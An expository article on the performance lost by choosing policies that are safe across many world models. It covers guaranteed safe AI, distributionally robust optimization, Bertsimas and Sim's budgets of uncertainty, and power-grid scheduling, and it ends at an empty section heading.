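# The price of robustness when AI policies must be safe across all plausible world models

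## What it means to be safe in every plausible world model, and how the loss is measured

The price of robustness is the performance a decision-maker gives up by choosing a policy that performs acceptably under many possible descriptions of the world instead of the policy that looks best under one. Planners of factories, reservoirs and power systems have long dealt with this trade-off. It matters for AI safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI would let a system act only when its actions are safe under every description of the world that the evidence has not ruled out. Such a system will sometimes turn down an action that would have been both profitable and harmless, and the size of this loss affects whether anyone would choose to run the system.

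A *world model* gives the probability of each outcome when an action is taken in a given situation. It can be a few equations for the water level behind a dam or a large simulator trained on data. Much of the theory uses a type of world model called a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which models step-by-step decisions and assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that determines what to do after each possible sequence of observations.

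Designers usually begin with a *best-estimate model* (or *nominal model*), the single model they would use if they ignored uncertainty about models. To account for that uncertainty, they can keep several models, give each a probability based on the data, and pick the policy with the highest average value under these probabilities, which are called the *posterior*. Or they can leave out the probabilities and specify an *uncertainty set*, the models under which a policy must perform well or stay safe. A *robust policy* either has the best worst-case result over the set or meets a safety limit under every model in it.

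When the members of the set are probability distributions, the approach is called *distributionally robust optimization*. It estimates a distribution, considers every distribution within a fixed distance of it, and chooses the decision that does best under the worst of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to statistics, operations research and control theory. A related idea is the *credal set*, a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief too vague for a single distribution. For example, a forecaster who says only that the chance of a flood is between 1 and 5 percent holds a credal set. If the flood would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is between 1 and 5. "Convex" means that every mixture of two members is also a member. Including these mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two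 expected losses can't exceed the larger one.

Guarantees of this kind depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the models considered. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) states that if the true value function belongs to the set, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the chosen policy's actual value. The bound may fail if the truth lies outside the set.

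### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They were motivated by the limits of testing. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures, can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. They note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Tests also assume that inputs in use will resemble those in testing, but powerful AI is likely to create situations that nobody has seen before.

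Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The set may contain a single distribution or be a credal set. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range, even if a higher score is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because doing so relieves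 the pressure to keep optimizing.

The framework uses sets of possibilities because some parts of the world, especially people, are hard to predict precisely. An account of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable may be unattainable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a class of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. They also rank ways of handling the world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The highest-ranked option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds, but it is hard to think of a useful action that would meet that requirement.

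Because the world may be too complicated for any model to be accurate enough, the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as confidence in the model falls. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. With ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37 percent. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs either a very reliable model or a set of models so wide that the truth seldom falls outside it, and widening the set reduces performance.

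That loss is separate from what Dalrymple and colleagues call the "safety tax", the expense of carrying out a safety measure. They expect some of the tax to shrink with each new system, once good specifications and verification tools exist. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has a similar expectation for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA (2025) dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the money goes to tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts. Proofs that took less work would make guarantees easier to get, but a cautious policy would still earn less than a bold one each time the bold one turned out to be harmless.

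### Two demands, and a worked example

"Safe in every plausible model" covers two different demands. A designer can maximize the worst-case value: find each policy's lowest value over the set, then take the policy whose lowest value is highest. Or the designer can maximize value under the best-estimate model, subject to a harm limit that must hold under every model in the set. Guaranteed safe AI asks for a limit. (A Bayesian variant bounds the probability of harm over the theories that remain plausible given the data.)

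An invented example shows how much the two demands can differ. It has four models, with posterior probabilities in brackets, and four policies. Model A is the best estimate. Idle is the *fallback*, an action or policy known to be safe under every model considered, such as doing nothing or asking a human.

| Policy | A (0.90) | B (0.09) | C (0.0099) | D (0.0001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
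| Fast | 100 | 80 | −500 | −500 | 92.2 |
| Careful | 80 | 75 | 20 | −50 | 78.9 |
| Hedged | 60 | 60 | 60 | −10 | 60.0 |
| Idle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

A designer who averages over the posterior chooses Fast. Its average is 90 + 7.2 − 4.95 − 0.05 = 92.2, so the two disasters together subtract only 5 points. Now suppose the designer wants robustness and adds models to the uncertainty set one at a time, starting with the most probable. Each loss below is how much lower the chosen policy scores than Fast if A is true.

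| Uncertainty set | Best worst case | Loss under A | Best under A, with at least 0 in every model | Loss under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | 0 | Fast | 0 |
| A, B | Fast | 0 | Fast | 0 |
| A, B, C | Hedged | 40 | Careful | 20 |
| A, B, C, D | Idle | 90 | Idle | 90 |

With A and B in the set, Fast still has the best worst case, 80 against 75 for Careful, so caution loses no performance. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a similar general result for MDPs judged on long-run average reward. Some policy that is optimal for the best-estimate model is also close to optimal for the worst case, within a margin that shrinks as the set gets smaller.

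Adding C to the set of plausible models rules out Fast under both demands. The designer who maximizes the worst case switches to Hedged, which earns 60 whichever of the three models is true. The designer who only needs a payoff of at least 0 can run Careful, whose lowest payoff is 20. Moving from Careful to Hedged lowers the payoff under A by 20 points and raises it under C from 20 to 60. Only the designer who maximizes the worst case has to make this trade, because of a model with a probability of just under 1 percent.

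Adding D raises the loss to 90 under both demands. D has a probability of one in ten thousand and changes Fast's average by only a twentieth of a point, but inside an uncertainty set it counts as much as A. So the loss rises in jumps, because the set affects it only by changing which policy the designer chooses. The designer can widen the set for a while without increasing the loss, and then one more model, however improbable, removes most of the payoff. Changing the floor also produces jumps. With all four models in the set, the loss is 90 with a floor of 0, 40 with a floor of −10, which makes Hedged acceptable again, and 20 with a floor of −50, which makes Careful acceptable again.

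When the designer can adjust a policy continuously, the loss can grow more gradually. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for small sets, minimizing the worst-case expected cost is nearly the same as minimizing the ordinary expected cost plus a penalty for how widely the cost varies. For one common family of sets of size ε, the penalty is √ε times the standard deviation of the cost. They are also sceptical of the usual practice of making the set large enough to contain the truth with, say, 95 percent confidence, because they see no reason to expect a figure fixed without regard to the data or the objective to go with good performance on new data.

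Idle caps the loss in the example at 90. If the fallback earns f in every model, a designer who maximizes the worst case will choose a policy that earns at least f in every model, including A, so the loss under A is at most 100 − f. The same cap applies to the designer with a harm limit, provided that the fallback meets the limit. A better fallback lowers the cap. If Idle earned 50, for example, the loss from admitting D would be 50. Without Idle, no policy meets the floor of 0 in all four models, so the designer with the limit has nothing to run. But a fallback does not always reduce the loss. Without Idle, the designer who maximizes the worst case would choose Hedged and lose 40, which is less than with Idle available.

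All of this assumes that the fallback is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is on the road is not safe. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state, and monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

### Three measures of the loss

The losses in the example suppose that A is true, and a designer cannot know that. Write V(policy, model) for the value of a policy under a model. Let *b* be the best-estimate policy and *r* the robust policy, let M be the best-estimate model and T the true one, and let *o* be the *oracle policy*, the best policy for someone who knows T. No real designer has the oracle policy, but it makes a useful yardstick. Then:

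- loss under the best-estimate model = V(b, M) − V(r, M)
- loss under the true model = V(b, T) − V(r, T)
- gap to the oracle = V(o, T) − V(r, T)

The loss under the best-estimate model is never negative, because *b* is by definition the best policy under M. A designer can compute this loss before acting. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses the term "price of robustness" in this sense and takes it from Bertsimas and Sim's work on linear planning problems.

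The loss under the true model can have either sign. If C is true, Hedged earns 60 and Fast earns −500, so the loss from running Hedged is −560, which is to say a large gain. The gap to the oracle is again never negative. For Hedged it is 40 if A is true and zero if C is true, since nothing does better than Hedged there. The gap for *r* equals the gap for *b* plus the loss under the true model, so a robust policy can trail the oracle by a long way and still beat the policy it replaced. (Minimax regret, another rule for choosing under uncertainty, makes the largest oracle gap over the set as small as possible.)

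*Learning Against Nature* (2026) measures the loss from robustness by comparing the robust learner with an oracle that knows the process generating the data. The oracle's mean squared error falls exponentially in the number of observations n, while the robust learner's falls only at the rate e^(−Ξ√n), for some constant Ξ. Both errors go to zero, so the loss is a delay in reaching a given accuracy. If the constants in the two exponents were equal, the robust learner would need 10,000 observations to match the oracle's error after 100.

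Some published figures measure the loss differently. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), on buying electricity at uncertain prices, compares the optimal cost of the robust plan, including its allowance for adverse prices, with the optimal cost of a plan that ignores the uncertainty. In the four-model example, this method would give a loss of 20 from admitting B, because the guaranteed payoff drops from 100 to 80, even though the designer runs Fast either way. This figure combines the effect of changing behaviour with the effect of changing the planner's assumptions about the world, so it should not be compared with a loss under the best-estimate model.

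A simulated reservoir shows how much the choice of model matters. *InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) tested a water-release policy hedged against errors in its inflow model on 3,000 random inflow paths. When the inflows followed the best-estimate model, hedging raised the mean cost by 4.6 percent and lowered the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes by 11.2 percent. In a dry-season stress test, mean inflow was 40 percent below the estimate, the kind of error the hedge guarded against. Hedging then made no detectable difference to the mean cost, but it lowered the average cost of the worst tenth by 11.5 percent. The reservoir is a stylized benchmark, so the percentages are weak evidence about real dams.

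### The optimizer's curse

A robust policy can also outperform the best-estimate policy when there is no disaster to avoid, because the best-estimate policy tends to be worse than it looks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces a bias because it favors options with large positive errors. The bias grows with the number of options, and with a hundred the expected disappointment would be about 2.5.

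The general argument is short. If the estimate of every policy's value is right on average, then

E[max V(π, M)] ≥ max E[V(π, M)] = max V(π, T),

where π ranges over the policies and the expectation E runs over the data from which the designer estimated M. The inequality holds because the maximum inside the expectation can adapt to the errors in each data set. On the left is the value that the designer expects to get, averaged over data sets, and on the right is the most that anyone could get. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the proof in terms of losses.

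The curse weakens when one option is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their original paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are separated by 1, and at 0.07 when they are separated by 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of 1, so the curse is considerably more persistent than that figure suggested.

A model of the wrong form can do more damage than noise. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimization can systematically exploit prediction errors even when a model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a straight line predicts outcomes from treatment levels between 0 and 1 and fits the historical data very accurately. The line slopes upward,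 so the optimizer prescribes level 1, where the true outcome is zero. The gap between the predicted and true outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

Kuhn and colleagues observe that best-estimate decisions tend to earn less than predicted, while robust decisions earn at least as much as predicted if the true distribution is in the set. But this doesn't mean that robust decisions earn more than best-estimate ones. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, examined when they do, taking as the best-estimate decision the one with the highest average reward on the sample. The robust decision earns less on that sample by construction. On new data, a little robustness helps if it shifts the decision in a direction that raises the true expected reward. If that direction lowers the reward, a small shift the opposite way helps, which corresponds to planning for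 the *best* case in the set. With a moderate amount of data, one of these two shifts will generally beat the best-estimate decision, though not necessarily the robust one. However, optimistic decisions are always more sensitive to model error, and with unlimited data neither approach can beat the best-estimate decision. In their later paper, Gotoh and colleagues add that any improvement in expected reward from robustness is likely to be small.

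Smith and Winkler instead proposed adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. This corrects the over-promising without planning for the worst case, so the argument for planning over a whole set of models has to rest mainly on distrust of the probabilities. In the four-model example, if any probability added to C is taken from A, Fast has a higher average than Careful only while the probability of C is below about 3.4 percent. The posterior probability of C is about 1 percent. For a disaster that has never happened, few data sets could be used to distinguish 1 percent from 3.4 percent.

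## Linear planning problems with uncertain data

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness* deals with linear programming, a method that planners use to allocate limited resources. A linear program chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ that make a total value as large as possible while respecting limits of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

In a factory, xⱼ might be the number of units of product j, aⱼ the machine hours each unit takes, and b the hours available. The coefficients aⱼ are estimates, and the best plan usually meets several limits exactly, so a small error can make it impossible to carry out. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied 90 programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. In 13 of them, changing the imprecise coefficients by 0.01 percent could make the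 best-estimate solution break a constraint by more than 50 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed robust solutions and found, to their surprise, that the objective values were almost as good as those of the best-estimate solutions.

So the price can be close to zero. How high it goes depends largely on which combinations of errors the planner insists on surviving.

### From the worst of everything to ellipsoids

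Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required a plan to stay within its limits for every combination of data from given convex sets. Suppose that each coefficient can deviate from its estimate aⱼ by at most dⱼ in either direction. Soyster's protected constraint is then

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a reserve large enough to cover every coefficient moving the wrong way by its full amount at once. An ordinary linear program can still find the best plan, and the plan never fails if the intervals are right. But with many coefficients, the planner accepts a worse objective value to guard against a coincidence that will practically never happen. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this kind of protection "extremely conservative".

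Their own approach, for which they had laid the foundations in *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), replaces the box of possible coefficients with an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where many coefficients are at their extremes together. The protected constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + θ √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

where the planner picks θ. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of breaking the constraint is below exp(−θ²/2), however many coefficients there are. With θ = 6, that is less than one in ten million.

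Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that this guarantee can hold even when the ellipsoid contains no combination of coefficients that can actually occur. For θ = 6, this happens when there are more than 36 coefficients and each always lands at one end of its interval, with equal probability for each end. The guarantee still holds because the errors in different coefficients are independent and mostly cancel when added up. Realizability, in the sense of the truth lying inside the set, is therefore sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

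A portfolio of 150 shares illustrates the ellipsoidal method. The expected year-end value of each dollar invested rises in equal steps from about 1.15 for share 1 to 1.20 for share 150, and the possible deviation rises from 0.024 to 0.290. The best-estimate plan puts everything into share 150, and half the time it loses 9 percent of the money. Soyster's method puts everything into share 1, which has the best worst case. With θ = 1.5, the ellipsoidal method spreads the money equally over all 150 shares. In 3,600 simulated years, this portfolio always returned at least 11 percent. Its expected value was about 1.18, roughly two cents per dollar less than the best-estimate plan's, but its standard deviation was 0.017 instead of 0.29.

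The drawback is that the square root turns the linear program into a conic quadratic program. Solvers handle these programs efficiently when the quantities can vary continuously. When some must be whole numbers, as in choosing which power plants to switch on, nonlinear uncertainty sets make the problem harder for commercial software to solve (Goldberg, Poss and Shtern, 2025, *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*).

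### A budget of uncertainty

Bertsimas and Sim kept the problem linear. The planner sets a budget Γ, a number between 0 and n, and the plan must survive any Γ of the n uncertain coefficients moving adversely by their full amounts. (If Γ is not a whole number, one further coefficient moves by the remaining fraction.) The constraint is

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

With Γ = 0 this is the best-estimate constraint, and with Γ = n it is Soyster's.

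"The Γ largest" depends on the plan, so the constraint doesn't look linear. But the reserve is itself the answer to a small linear program, in which an adversary divides Γ units of attack among the coefficients, with at most one unit for each. By linear programming duality, the same reserve is the smallest possible value of

Γz + Σ pⱼ, with z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ| and z, pⱼ ≥ 0.

Take four terms dⱼ|xⱼ| equal to 6, 4, 3 and 1, with Γ = 2. The two largest add up to 10. Setting z = 4 gives Γz = 8, and the first term exceeds z by 2, so the total is again 10. No allowed choice of z and the p's gives less than 10, so a planner can write Γz + Σ pⱼ into the constraint and let the solver choose z and the p's along with the plan. This adds one variable z for the constraint and one pⱼ for each of its uncertain coefficients, so the program grows in proportion to the number of uncertain coefficients but stays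 linear. For problems of choosing among discrete items or routes, *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) notes that the robust version with uncertain costs can be solved in polynomial time whenever the original can. If the planner instead lists a finite set of scenarios and guards against each, all the non-trivial problems of this kind become NP-hard.

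What happens if more than Γ coefficients move? The plan will usually survive, because some of the others will move favorably. Write each error as ηⱼdⱼ, with ηⱼ between −1 and 1, and let Γ be a whole number. To break the constraint, the errors must use up the whole reserve. Dividing by the smallest term that the reserve covers gives the condition

Σ γⱼηⱼ > Γ,

where each weight γⱼ is at most 1. If the ηⱼ are independent and symmetric, a standard inequality bounds the chance of this by exp(−tΓ + nt²/2) for any positive t. The best choice is t = Γ/n, and so

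P(violation) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

Γ therefore has to grow only with the square root of n. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, from which they computed the budgets that keep the chance of violation under 1 percent:

| Uncertain coefficients in the constraint | Budget Γ | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

Accepting a 1 percent risk saves the planner nothing when there are five uncertain numbers, but when there are 2,000, guarding against a twentieth of them is enough. The exponential formula would instead require guarding against about 30 of 100 numbers, or 136 of 2,000.

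### What the protection cost in three experiments

Bertsimas and Sim first tried the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks from 200 items to fill a capacity of 4,000. The values of the items are known, but each weight can be off by up to 10 percent. Ignoring the errors gives a load worth 5,592. Full protection against them gives 5,283, a loss of 5.5 percent. This is less than the 9 percent of capacity held back, because the planner leaves out the items worth least for their weight. With Γ at about 37, the loss is 1.54 percent, a little over a quarter of the loss under full protection, and the chance of overloading is at most 0.57 percent.

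The second experiment reuses the 150-share portfolio. As Γ rises from zero, the money spreads across more shares, and between about Γ = 17 and Γ = 40 the best portfolio stays the same. It holds every share, with less money in the riskier ones, so that each share puts an equal sum at risk. Its mean value is 1.168, and its lowest value in the simulations was 1.125. At about Γ = 41, the solution jumps to share 1 alone. The mean drops to 1.150, the lowest value rises slightly to 1.127, and the standard deviation almost doubles, from 0.013 to 0.024.

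The jump happens because the single-share portfolio has the better worst case once Γ reaches 41. In the spread-out portfolio, each adverse move lowers the return by about 0.001, so 41 of them lower it by 0.042. The single-share portfolio can suffer only one adverse move, which lowers its return by 0.024. If the returns are independent, though, the chance of falling short of the worst case was already below 0.1 percent at Γ = 40. Beyond that point, the planner gives up nearly two cents on the dollar for protection against events that almost never happen, and gets a less predictable return.

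The third experiment used PILOT4, a notoriously fragile NETLIB program. A change of 0.01 percent in its coefficients can make the best-estimate solution violate a constraint by 210,000 percent. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of up to 2 percent in the coefficients that seemed unnecessarily precise. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11 percent, and relaxing it helped little unless they accepted unrealistically high chances of violation. They attributed this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint. By the sharper bound, a constraint with 29 uncertain coefficients needs a budget of about 13 or 14 to bring the chance of violation under 1 percent, and constraints with fewer need a budget that covers a larger share of them.

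All three figures are losses under the best-estimate model. They differ more because of how many errors can cancel each other out than because of how large the errors are.

### Independent and shared errors

Cancellation requires independence. Bertsimas and Sim extended their model to correlated data by tracing the errors back to common sources:

true aⱼ = estimated aⱼ + Σₖ ηₖgₖⱼ.

Here ηₖ is the size of the disturbance from source k, between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ is how strongly that source affects coefficient j. The sources are independent, but one source can change many coefficients at once. The budget Γ now limits how many sources act adversely, and the number of sources K replaces n in the bound, which becomes exp(−Γ²/2K). A constraint with 2,000 coefficients and ten sources of error needs protection against about eight of the ten.

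Suppose that the weights in the knapsack all come from one scale, which is equally likely to read 10 percent too high or 10 percent too low. The errors then all go in the same direction, so any load heavier than full protection allows will be too heavy half the time. A planner who wants to keep that risk to 1 percent has to accept the entire 5.5 percent loss. With independent errors of the same size, the loss was about 1.5 percent.

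A small error shared by all items can require a larger reserve than bigger independent errors. With 200 items of similar weight and independent errors of up to 10 percent, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a budget of about 34, or a reserve of 1.7 percent of the total weight. A scale that might be off by 1.7 percent on every item requires the same reserve. With 2,000 items, the reserve for independent errors falls to about 0.5 percent, while the reserve for the shared error stays at 1.7 percent.

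Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, proved a bound that holds however the errors depend on each other. Applied to a budget set, it weakens the guarantee from exp(−Γ²/2n) to exp(−Γ²/2n²), so Γ has to grow in proportion to n to keep the same guarantee. The weaker formula doesn't help in choosing a budget, because even at Γ = n, where the reserve covers every possible error, it gives an upper bound of 61 percent on the chance of violation. A planner who can't rule out a common cause is left with roughly Soyster's method, which protects against every error reaching its worst value at once.

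Uncertainty about which world model is true resembles the single scale, because a policy may rest on thousands of predictions that all come from one model. If that model underestimates how quickly people react to a price change, it does so in every market and every week, so the errors add up instead of averaging out over more decisions. In the four-model example, only the identity of the true model was uncertain, so there were no separate errors to cancel. The low price of robustness in the knapsack and the portfolio is therefore a poor guide to the price of being safe in every plausible world model.

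The resemblance is only partial. A world model may have many separately measured parameters, whose errors can cancel as errors in the item weights do. How much they cancel depends on how many independent ways the model could be wrong, and a mistaken assumption about how the world works may be only one.

### Are such budgets too cautious or too lax?

*When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) calls the budget set one of the most popular in practice. Yet Fairbrother and colleagues observe that after more than 20 years it remains "largely unknown" how to construct one from data in a principled way. The modeler has to supply Γ and an interval for each coefficient, and Bertsimas and Sim's bound does not show whether the intervals are right.

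Budget sets did badly in one of the few comparisons on real data. In *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018) used 46 days of traffic measurements from Chicago to plan routes between 200 random pairs of places. They built six kinds of uncertainty set, each in 20 sizes, from three quarters of the measurements and tested the routes on the rest. Ellipsoids gave good and stable trade-offs between average and worst travel times. Even shrinking every interval by the same factor worked better than budget sets. Larger budgets increased average travel times, which is the price of robustness, without the expected improvement in bad traffic.

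Their data also complicate the argument about shared errors. When Chassein and colleagues removed all correlations between roads from their ellipsoids, average travel times changed by less than 0.002 percent and average worst-case times by less than 0.005 percent. This is probably because congestion slows competing routes together, so their ranking stays the same. If so, a shared error can leave the choice among options unaffected but still invalidate a guarantee about the result, such as a promise to arrive within 40 minutes or a limit on harm.

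Dependence can also make robust plans too cautious when errors in different constraints offset each other. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which two amounts must add up to 1, subject to two constraints with one uncertain coefficient each. Each coefficient can be as low as ½, but the two always add up to 2, so when one is low the other is high. A planner who saw the coefficients before choosing could always find a plan that works. But the robust problem has no solution, because it protects each constraint separately and so requires a plan that would work even if both coefficients were ½. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and Den Hertog, 2017) developed a method that still applies when the standard robust problem has no solution. The method found plans that guard against most of the uncertainty with a low price of robustness.

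Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, also obtained less conservative solutions than the ordinary budget gives for a class of problems with uncertain resources. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend checking the risk again once the plan is known, because a bound for that particular plan is often much tighter than one that must hold for every plan. If the risk is far below the target, the planner can lower Γ and recover some of the loss.

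A planner who sizes the set from past forecast errors need not assume that the errors in different coefficients are independent. Suppose the planner has a forecasting model and 99 observations that were not used to train it, and makes the set just large enough to include all 99 forecast errors. By a theorem in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025), the next error has at most a 1 percent chance of falling outside the set, provided that all the observations come independently from the same process. Better forecasts make the set smaller, so the plan gives up less performance to guard against it. Safety does not require the set to cover the errors, however, as the empty ellipsoid showed. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) therefore starts from a set sized in this way and adjusts it according to how often the resulting decisions break a constraint.

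Fairbrother and colleagues fit a budget set to a list of observed scenarios and bound what the planner loses by using the set instead of the list. They find the factor α by which the scenarios must grow to dominate the budget set, and the factor β by which the budget set must grow to dominate the scenarios. A plan that is optimal for the budget set then has a worst-case cost over the observed scenarios of at most αβ times the best possible. In their small example the factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the plan's worst-case cost is at most 56 percent above the best possible. The bound applies only to the observed scenarios, so it doesn't cover disasters missing from the list.

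Goldberg and colleagues build dependence between uncertain quantities into the uncertainty set by limiting how much neighboring quantities, such as delays on adjacent stretches of road, can differ. Where data are too thin to estimate correlations, they use physical knowledge or expert judgment to set these limits. In their experiments, the resulting plans performed about as well as those based on ellipsoidal sets and took much less time to compute.

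*Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for constraints that must never be violated, and that the uncertainty set must contain every value the uncertain data can take. Soyster imposed the same requirement, and there may be no plan that meets it when a quantity has no known upper bound.

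## Scheduling power plants on an electricity grid

In Bertsimas and Sim's linear model, the planner sets every quantity before learning any of the true coefficients. A grid operator has to set only part of the plan in advance. Large power plants can take hours to start, so the operator decides a day ahead which ones will run in each hour, a problem called *unit commitment*. The next day, the operator learns the actual demand and wind and can still raise or lower the output of the running plants. The operator has to cut off some customers if too few plants are running, which engineers call *load shedding*, and has paid to start unneeded plants if too many are.

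Grid operators usually schedule power plants for a forecast and add a safety margin. European operators, for example, buy reserve capacity separately and apply the N−1 rule, under which the grid must keep working if any one component fails.

### Deciding in two stages

The robust version replaces the forecast with an uncertainty set U. Write x for the commitments, u for what the operator learns later (demand, renewable output, failed lines) and y for the adjustments made in response. The problem is then

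min over x of { c(x) + max over u in U of [ min over y in Y(x, u) of q(y) ] },

where c is the cost of the day-ahead decisions, q is the cost of the adjustments, and Y(x, u) contains the adjustments still possible once x and u are settled. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For given commitments and a given outcome, the operator adjusts as cheaply as possible. An imaginary adversary, who knows this, picks the outcome that makes the cheapest adjustment most expensive. The operator chooses commitments with that adversary in mind.

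Mahmutoğulları and Ergun (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem*, credit Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues for introducing this model with budgets of uncertainty, which limit how many quantities can go wrong together. They solve their own version using column-and-constraint generation. The solver finds the cheapest schedule for a short list of outcomes, then searches U for the outcome that would make this schedule most expensive, adds it to the list and repeats. Each schedule's cost against the short list is a lower bound on the best achievable worst-case cost, because the list leaves out some outcomes in U. Its cost against the worst outcome in U is an upper bound, and the solver stops when the two bounds nearly meet.

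### What the freedom to adapt is worth

In a hypothetical example, two towns have no power line between them, and forecast demand in each is 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Demand in either town may differ from the forecast by up to 40 MW, but the two deviations together never exceed 40 MW. Keeping a plant running costs €10 per MW of capacity, and generating costs another €50 per MW.

| Plan | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost in the worst case |
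|---|---|---|
| Best estimate: 100 MW running in each town | €12,000 | load shedding |
| Robust, output fixed in advance at 140 MW in each | €16,800 | €16,800 |
| Robust, 140 MW running in each, output adjusted later | €12,800 | €14,800 |

Both robust plans need 140 MW available in each town, since the extra demand could appear in either. The fixed plan also has to generate all 280 MW, although total demand never exceeds 240 MW. When the forecast is right, the fixed plan costs 40 percent more than the best-estimate plan. The adaptive plan costs 7 percent more, because it keeps the extra capacity ready without running it.

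If the uncertainty set is symmetric around the forecast, the best fixed plan's worst case costs at most twice the best adaptive plan's. Demand can't be negative, so no town's demand can exceed twice its forecast, or else the mirror-image outcome would be below zero. Doubling every decision the adaptive plan makes when the forecast is right therefore gives a fixed plan that covers every outcome, at no more than twice the adaptive plan's worst-case cost. *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization Problems* (Bertsimas and Goyal, 2010) proves this bound, along with a bound of four for problems in which the costs are uncertain too. In the example, demand never exceeds 1.4 times the forecast, so the same argument gives a bound of 1.4. The actual ratio of the worst cases is 1.14.

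Lopsided sets have no such limit. If exactly one of n towns will need power and nobody knows which, the fixed plan has to generate enough for all n. The doubling argument also assumes that the operator has enough plants to double output and can throw surplus electricity away. On a real grid, supply has to match demand continuously, so the operator usually couldn't carry out a plan that fixed all output in advance.

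Two-stage models have the opposite fault of allowing too much adaptation. The adversary reveals the whole day at once, and the model then sets the output for every hour with that knowledge. A slow plant can therefore start raising its output at ten o'clock to meet a noon surge that no real operator would have foreseen. Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, revealed the information hour by hour instead. To keep the problem solvable, they restricted later decisions to linear responses to what the operator has observed. On a real system with 2,736 buses (the connection points of a grid), their schedules significantly outperformed both deterministic and two-stage robust schedules in operating cost and reliability. A robust plan can therefore lose money by assuming either more or less flexibility than the operator will have.

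### Robust schedules against safety margins

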